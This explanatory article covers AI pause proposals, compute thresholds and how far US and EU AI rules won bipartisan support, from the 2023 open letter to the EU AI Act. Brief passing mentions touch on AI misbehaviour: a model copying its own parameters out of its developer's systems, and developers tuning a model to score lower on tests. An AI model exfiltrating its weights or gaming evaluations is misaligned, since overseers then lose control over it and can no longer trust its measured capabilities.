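# AI pauses, compute thresholds and the AI rules that win support from both parties

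## What a pause, a compute threshold and bipartisan support are

Since 2023, artificial intelligence policy has concentrated on a small class of systems called frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To train one, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to run enormous quantities of text and other data through a program. Over weeks or months, the chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts the data well. Many people who worry about dangerous AI want governments to act at the training stage, because nobody can misuse a model that does not exist yet.

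In the United States, proposals for AI rules go to legislatures where Republicans and Democrats disagree about much else. Some AI rules have won votes from both parties and become law, while others have stalled. Comparing them requires a clear account of what each rule would do and a better measure of support than a press release naming one politician from each party.

### Pauses, thresholds and caps

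A pause is a temporary halt, by agreement or by law, to training or releasing AI models above a stated level. In principle it ends on a set date or once developers meet a set condition. The best-known proposal for a pause, an open letter published in March 2023, called for AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

A compute threshold is a legal limit on training compute above which a developer has duties such as notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft or reporting accidents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above the threshold remains legal as long as the developer meets these duties. The US executive order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act both work this way, with different numbers and duties.

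A compute cap uses the same kind of number as a threshold, but bans training above it. In the simple version described in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), states would adopt a cap and gather AI chips into monitored data centres so that inspectors could check compliance. People could still run existing models, which is called inference. Licensing falls between a threshold and a cap. A developer needs permission to train above the number, and how close that comes to a ban depends on how often the regulator refuses.

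The literature uses "compute threshold" inconsistently. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his cap as a regime built around "training compute thresholds". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation of an international agreement becomes possible, which is much closer to a cap than to a reporting rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt the training of models beyond a computational threshold, so it uses a cap to achieve a pause. These differences matter when legislators vote, because a vote for a reporting duty on very large models is not a vote to stop anyone from building them.

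A pause need not involve a compute threshold, and pauses can differ in what they demand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of ways to slow a leading AI company, describes two versions. In the first, the company stops all research and uses every chip to serve customers, so a regulator has to check that no chip is training or improving a model. In the second, the company stops work on stronger models and moves the freed chips to safety research. The regulator then has to check that chips labelled "safety" are really used for safety work, which is harder because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

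Gan also distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of the current one being in use. A pause on training removes only the first danger while it lasts, and does not address a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett's cap has the same gap by design, which he accepts because he thinks today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly treats limits on training, inference and the further tuning of a trained model as separate powers.

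### How to count training compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

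For a whole training run the arithmetic has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, gives developers this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it delivers in practice. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent on its methods page, *Estimation*.

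Take 20,000 chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about the speed of an NVIDIA H100 (the Commission uses 989 trillion), at 35 per cent utilisation:

- 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 7 × 10^18 FLOP every second
- 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.43 million seconds, or 17 days
- 10^26 FLOP takes about 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days

These two totals recur in the debate because the EU's threshold is 10^25 and the 2023 US order used 10^26. The example cluster is not especially large. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and 100,000 of the same chips would reach 10^26 in about 33 days.

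Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula. At 50 per cent, the example cluster reaches 10^25 in under 12 days; at 30 per cent, it takes more than 19. Utilisation also changes within a single project. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report in which developers applied the EU formula to their own model, estimates it at 85 per cent for training on long sequences, 66 per cent for a stage that teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, and 35 per cent for the first stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a wide margin of error on the last. The Commission allows some error, asking for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent.

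A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design instead of from the hardware. For many large language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). One of the Commission's examples, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

Experts and the law differ on which compute to count. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts cumulative compute, including what a developer uses to generate private artificial training data, even data it later discards, but excluding safety tests and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that later adjustments usually add around 1 per cent (14 per cent in the largest case they found, excluding one small robotics model) and that many different companies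 make them repeatedly, so counting them all would be a burden for little gain.

### Why regulators chose compute

A large part of a compute threshold's appeal is that regulators can apply it before a model is trained. A regulator who wants developers to guard a model against theft, or to test it before release, needs to know in time which models the rule covers. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, and they don't know how many users it has until after release. But companies plan multimillion-dollar training runs in detail, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts.

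Training compute is a single number that somebody can calculate. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cannot easily cut training compute without weakening the model, at least while using the same methods. Heim and Koessler add that firms that rent out chips could confirm a customer's total without seeing the model's design. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has set up an independent technical check.

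Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. Universities and start-ups mostly spend less than this, which makes a high threshold easier to defend against the charge that it crushes small firms. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

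As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold that covers only a handful of large developers may cover a whole industry five years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the 10^26 figure was supposed to rise over time for this reason.

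Whether training compute tracks what a model can do is a separate question from convenience, and a much more disputed one. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want it only as a first filter that triggers closer inspection. *Beyond Training* (2026) also found no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model does after training when it answers questions.

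### How a bill becomes law in the United States

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a federal bill, alone or with co-sponsors. It goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills go no further. If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leaders may bring it to the floor. The House decides by simple majority. The Senate does too, but 60 of its 100 members must usually vote to end debate first, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. An ordinary bill therefore needs senators from both parties, though certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

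Senate floor time is scarce, so a senator can ask the chamber to pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. The bill passes only if nobody objects, so a single senator, or an industry with one ally in the Senate, can hold up a bill that the other 99 senators would accept. When a bill passes this way, no senator of either party cared enough to block it, which is a demanding test for anything controversial, but no senator had to vote for it either. Leaders can also save floor time by attaching a bill to a large package that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. A vote for the package is then weak evidence of what a member thinks of the AI clause inside it.

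A president can also direct federal agencies by executive order, without a vote in Congress. A later president can revoke the order, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI when he took office.

States can regulate AI without waiting for Congress, because the Constitution leaves them a general power to legislate on matters such as safety, consumer protection and crime. A state AI law stands unless it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress preempts it, meaning that a federal rule overrides state laws on the subject. In most states one party controls both legislative chambers and the governor's office, and few legislatures have a requirement like the Senate's 60 votes, so a bill can become law in a single session. A big state's law also affects developers elsewhere, because any developer that wants customers in California has to comply with California's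 law. Companies that dislike state AI laws therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress to preempt them.

### Five measures of bipartisan support

"Bipartisan" can describe a bill with one friendly co-sponsor from the other party or a law that almost everyone voted for. Five measures, in rising order of strength, separate these cases, and later sections use them:

1. Sponsors from both parties. Signing on to a bill costs a member very little, and many bills with impressive pairs of sponsors never get a hearing.
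2. Committee votes. Members from both parties vote to send the bill forward. By then lobbyists have found it and members have had to settle on a text, although a committee may be friendlier to its subject than the whole chamber.
3. Floor votes. A roll-call vote, which records each legislator's choice, is the best evidence here because it shows the split within each party. A majority of both parties voting yes means far more than a party-line vote with two defectors.
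4. Enactment. Both chambers agree on one text, and the president or governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto.
5. Survival in court and in enforcement. The law withstands legal challenges, for instance under the First Amendment's protection of speech, and officials of either party go on applying it.

The later measures build on the earlier ones, but a law can be durable without being bipartisan. A state with one-party government can enact a rule and defend it in court without any votes from the other party. A bill can also meet several of the measures and still fail. California's SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. For state laws, another sign of support is that Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled legislatures independently pass similar rules.

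Polls broken down by party measure voters' opinions. Respondents do not have to choose between competing drafts, hear from companies that would lose money under a rule, or defend their choice in a primary election. Majorities of both parties' voters can favour a rule for years without any committee voting on it.

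## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a two-page open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium.

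The labs would use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would check their work. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling the models they already had, and other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered by AI) and legal liability for harm.

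The institute argued that competing labs were building systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also quoted OpenAI as saying that leading developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems and should agree to limit the growth of compute. The institute thought that point had arrived.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, advised on the text and signed it. Other signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, three DeepMind researchers and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. But the institute's list of prominent signatories includes no sitting member of Congress and nobody who ran OpenAI, Google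 DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that would have had to do most of the pausing. The best-known American politician on the list is Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate and then co-chair of the small Forward Party.

Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute blamed an early leak of the letter and began verifying names.

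### Where the line was, who would check it and when it would end

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute was a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example" apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

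Setting a compute threshold would have been awkward because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. A rival lab that wanted to comply with the letter would have needed a figure that only OpenAI had. Two weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) had to use an outside estimate to chart GPT-4's training compute, which it put about 700 per cent above that of the next closest model.

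The letter also did not specify who would verify a pause. In the April policy brief, the institute recommended that governments monitor computing in data centres, that chip sellers and cloud companies check their large customers, and that software built into chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These systems did not yet exist. Al Ramiah and other supporters of a pause, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, wrote in 2025 that the concrete mechanisms for a pause "remain underdeveloped", and admitted that some of their own proposals, particularly changes to chips, were not ready to use.

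The letter set a minimum of six months, but in the April brief the institute asked labs to pause until they had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A company considering the request could not tell whether the pause would last six months or a decade. The institute maintained that nobody could understand or predict these models, and on that view it is hard to see how any lab would have met the standard by September. It also didn't name a body to decide whether a lab had met it.

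In its FAQ, the institute gave the six months the more modest goal of getting competing companies to coordinate, and conceded that the wider governance measures would take longer. As a precedent it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is limited because the DNA researchers had chosen to stop, while the leading AI labs had not. The institute believed that the labs privately wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone.

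### Hype and present harms

One group of critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that the institute cited in the letter's first footnote. They replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflated the software's abilities and drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and synthetic media that pollutes public information. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies accountable for what their products produce.

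Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the Future of Life Institute had also cited, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a researcher for one sentence did not mean she endorsed the letter.

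The critics were also suspicious of the letter's backers. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI, the company a pause would have hurt most visibly. Tegmark answered that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

Much of this dispute was about priorities. The DAIR statement's signatories agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking, and did not argue that a pause would do damage. They objected to a campaign that made hypothetical future systems the main reason for regulating. The dispute still did political harm, because people who wanted much stricter rules for the same companies spent the week of the letter's release arguing with one another.

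### Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had spent two decades warning about AI, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little, though Nate Soares, who ran the institute, signed it. In an essay in TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. He estimated that making such a system safe could easily take 30 years. He thought engineers could not learn from failures as they normally do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

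He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and set a compute cap, a limit on the compute used for training. They would lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. His proposal was much more precise than the letter about what would be illegal.

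Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics accused him of calling for violence. In notes added over the next two days, he answered that all law and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that allies should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He admitted that striking a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a partial precedent. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

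His argument depends almost entirely on the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. A reader who accepts it will find six months absurdly short. Someone who puts the danger at a few per cent will find the risk of a nuclear exchange much harder to justify and the letter's milder request more reasonable.

*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that a moratorium would work only if every government and computing firm complied, though each would gain by defecting while the others stopped. It adds that inspectors might catch a cheat, but nobody could compel a large state to stop, and monitoring would require surveillance of computing worldwide. Tegmark was more optimistic in a 2023 interview with Albergotti, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He argued that few companies make the chips,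 inspectors could spot the biggest data centres from space, and no government wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. That last point gives a state a reason to control its own labs, but it does not settle what happens when a state thinks it can control the technology itself, and fear of losing to China makes that question harder.

### The overhang argument

Another objection is that a pause might make AI more dangerous when it ends. Chip makers would keep improving their products during a ban on large training runs. Once the ban ended, labs could use much more compute than before, and capabilities might jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. This stored-up potential is called a hardware overhang.

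Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay of 2023. She thinks gradual progress is much safer, because researchers can study each model, correct its faults and use it to help control the next. From 2006 to 2021 the computing power that a dollar bought in GPUs doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continues, the gain over a pause of *t* years is 2^(*t*/2.5):

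- six months: about 1.15 times as much compute per dollar
- three years: about 2.3 times
- ten years: 16 times
- twenty years: 256 times

Belrose gives the last two figures. Going by the first, the objection is weak against the letter's six-month minimum, if only chip prices are counted. Labs might also stockpile chips or raise more money while they waited, so 15 per cent is probably too low, but it is far from a sudden leap. The objection is much stronger against a halt of many years, or an open-ended pause that a government ends all at once.

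Estimates for the years in between vary widely. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming NVIDIA released three new generations of cards in that time, each four times better than the last. On Belrose's trend, it would buy 2.3 times as much.

The post also gives reasons to doubt that capabilities would leap after a pause. A real pause would discourage investment, research and new recruits, and the resulting shortages would persist after it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that labs learn from each large run, so a developer that skipped a training run of 10^27 FLOP would do worse at 10^28. To limit any leap, it suggests raising the compute ceiling gradually instead of removing it on a fixed date.

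The researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical precedents in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* and found no clear case. Readers proposed the naval treaties that restricted battleships between the world wars, after which the US fleet grew enormously. Heninger replied in the post's discussion that the tonnage data were unreliable, by a factor of ten in places, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. But governments have seldom halted a strategically important technology worldwide, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that overhang would not occur.

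Belrose also worried that a pause would hold back safety research. People trying to make AI do what its users intend could test their ideas only on models at GPT-4's level or below, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and, in her view, produced mostly theory that later proved irrelevant. Six months without a stronger model would have slowed their work only a little, but thirty years would have slowed it a great deal, unless, as Yudkowsky believes, the experiments themselves would kill everyone.

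### No pause, and closed forums in the Senate

No leading lab paused. In late May 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" (*FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps*, 2023). A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and asked lawmakers for mandatory audits and legal liability.

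The organisers had already begun to describe their aim differently. Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had wanted to make it respectable to discuss slowing down. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's request for labs to "immediately pause", though campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making deep fears about AI easier to voice. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors had undermined their credibility with developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. Hoffman had a company to protect, but his criticism mattered because any voluntary pause needed developers' consent.

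Governments did act on AI that year. The White House persuaded technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which Aguirre called "not nearly up to the task". President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety at a British summit in November. The institute counts these among the year's advances, along with the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. But the letter was not the only cause. The EU had a draft of its act before the letter appeared, and the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on AI in the same month as the letter.

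Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, sought support from both parties through nine meetings called AI Insight Forums. Senators heard from technology executives and invited experts, and Tegmark supplied a written statement. The press and public could not attend, and the Senate published no full record. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged Schumer in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public. Rotenberg had signed the pause letter. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the forums led to a report that emphasised funding for AI and offered little on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data had support from both parties but did not become law.

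Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because reporters and voters learned too little about the proposals to press for them. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, since most bills that get public hearings also fail.

No member of Congress introduced a bill to enact the six-month pause, and no committee or chamber voted on the proposal. It therefore fails to meet even the weakest of the five measures of bipartisan support, a sponsor from each party. The professors and chief executives who signed the letter gave up little by doing so, and their signatures committed no legislator to anything.

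By 2026 part of the debate was about whether a pause should be available for later use. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and promised research on the systems that would make this credible. The Internet Governance Project dismissed this as a revival of the 2023 letter, and noted that three years of progress had neither wiped out humanity nor caused mass unemployment. That is evidence against predictions of disaster from the first models after GPT-4, but weaker evidence against the letter, whose signatories feared that developers could not predict what the next system would do. The project's better point is that designing a way to verify a pause is easier than persuading rival states to accept it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and a 2026 letter by AI employees faced the same difficulty.

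## Two reporting thresholds: the US executive order of 2023 and the EU AI Act

On 30 October 2023, seven months after the open letter, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It set a training compute threshold above which developers had to tell the government what they were doing, but it did not ask anyone to stop training. Six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels agreed on a compute threshold for the EU's AI Act. The US threshold lasted less than fifteen months, while the EU threshold took effect in August 2025. A year after that, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules attached to the EU threshold.

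### What Executive Order 14110 required

Most of the order had nothing to do with compute. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred instructions on matters such as civil rights, visas for AI specialists, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. One subsection dealt with "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously help someone to make biological weapons, for example, or to carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to write a technical definition of these models. Until it did, three provisional numbers determined who had to report:

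- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
- a computing cluster in one data centre, with machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second

The cluster threshold is consistent with the first model threshold. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second has about 100,000 H100-class chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about a month at realistic utilisation. The government would therefore have learned of any site in the country that could train a reportable model that quickly, even if the developer did not disclose the model.

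The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model might become dangerous with far less compute. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^23 operations in about four hours. This threshold also covered existing models from the start. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, while no publicly known language model had yet reached 10^26.

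A developer above a threshold had to describe its training plans and its defences against theft and sabotage. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the holders were protecting them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order set no safety standard that a model had to meet and gave Commerce no power to block a release.

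### The Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 best known for letting the government have its orders filled before a manufacturer's other orders. Section 705 of the act also lets the president collect information from businesses to assess the industries that national defence depends on. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible faces up to a year in prison.

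The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter whether they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months, and would then answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau kept the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, but raised the minimum networking speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. It never issued a final rule.

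The government argued that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models, so officials needed to know what American companies could build and whether it was reliable. Section 705 does not require a war or a declared emergency, and Commerce had long used it to survey supply chains. Critics answered that Congress had written the section for surveys of industrial capacity, not for permanent supervision of software companies with no defence contracts. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

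The critics had a point about the quarterly reports, which looked more like regulation than a survey. Their case grew stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts need not defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But no court ruled on the AI reporting duty while it existed, so it remains unclear whether a future president could lawfully impose it again.

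### Revocation

In their platform of July 2024, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. President Trump revoked the order, along with dozens of Biden's others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order and to suspend or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The White House said Biden had burdened companies with unnecessary requirements that would stifle innovation.

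The claim about burdens is weak as a criticism of the reporting duty. The duty would have covered at most 15 companies, and a quarterly form costs little compared with a training run at 10^26, which by Heim and Koessler's estimate cost about $70 million in rented chips alone. The claim makes more sense as a criticism of the whole order, or of what the reports might lead to, since a later administration could have used the same numbers to decide who needed a licence. The complaint about left-wing ideas was aimed at the order's civil-rights provisions, not at compute. The thresholds were in the same order as provisions that Republicans disliked much more, and Trump revoked the whole order at once.

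The American reporting requirement also produced very little evidence because of its timing. Grok-3, the first model thought to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, came out a few weeks after the order was revoked. Companies sent the Commerce Department some information before then, but the Defense Production Act treats such reports as confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether officials found them useful.

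### The chip-export rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and continued to block nearly all sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. The rule also used the 10^26 threshold again, requiring a licence for the first time to export the weights of models trained with more than that many operations. The bureau exempted models whose developers had already published the weights, since anyone could download them.

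Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, argued that the rule would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission also objected, because 17 of the EU's 27 members were outside the favoured group. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. These objections were mostly about the chip quotas, but rescinding the whole rule also removed the control on weights and its compute threshold, just as revoking the executive order had removed an earlier threshold.

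The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more than 90 federal actions. It credited Trump with rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and proposed no compute threshold or mandatory reporting. It still asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks that had worried Biden's officials, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing became voluntary under federal policy, while state legislators in California and New York wrote the 10^26 threshold into their own bills.

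### How the European line works

The AI Act had much firmer political support than the American order. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and in May the member states' governments approved it unanimously. The rules on large models had been among the last points in dispute. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise put light duties on most models and heavier ones on the largest, and used training compute as the first test for the heavier duties.

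The light duties cover every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company or other body that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The American biological threshold is also 10^23 FLOP, but the two are unrelated. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

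The heavier duties cover models with "systemic risk", which under Article 51 are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute, unless the provider proves otherwise.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after the provider learns that it will. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before a large run starts. They report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they reached it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting, because later training may push the model over it. Because the permitted error is 30 per cent, a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 could be at 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold.

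When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safety measures don't count, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to contain. The extra duties apply while officials consider the case. If they accept the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

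This exemption should become easier to get over time because the Commission judges "most advanced" against current models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was near the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it in 2026. How far the exemption can make up for an ageing threshold depends on how generously officials grant it.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, benchmark results and reach. The act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The American order had no way to designate a specific model below its thresholds, so Commerce could only have changed the definition for everybody.

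For models in the class, Article 55 requires the provider to:

- test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The European Commission interprets serious incidents to include cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. Developers who publish their models for anyone to use are exempt from some of the lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The American order required developers to hand over test results, while the AI Act also requires them to run the tests and act on the results.

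Most providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

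Thousands of companies adapt existing models with extra training, and the act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission set another compute threshold for this, under which a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

- If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier becomes a provider above 2 × 10^25.
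- If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For other general-purpose models with an unknown figure, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A company that crosses the line with a systemic-risk model takes on the heavier duties and has to notify the Commission itself.

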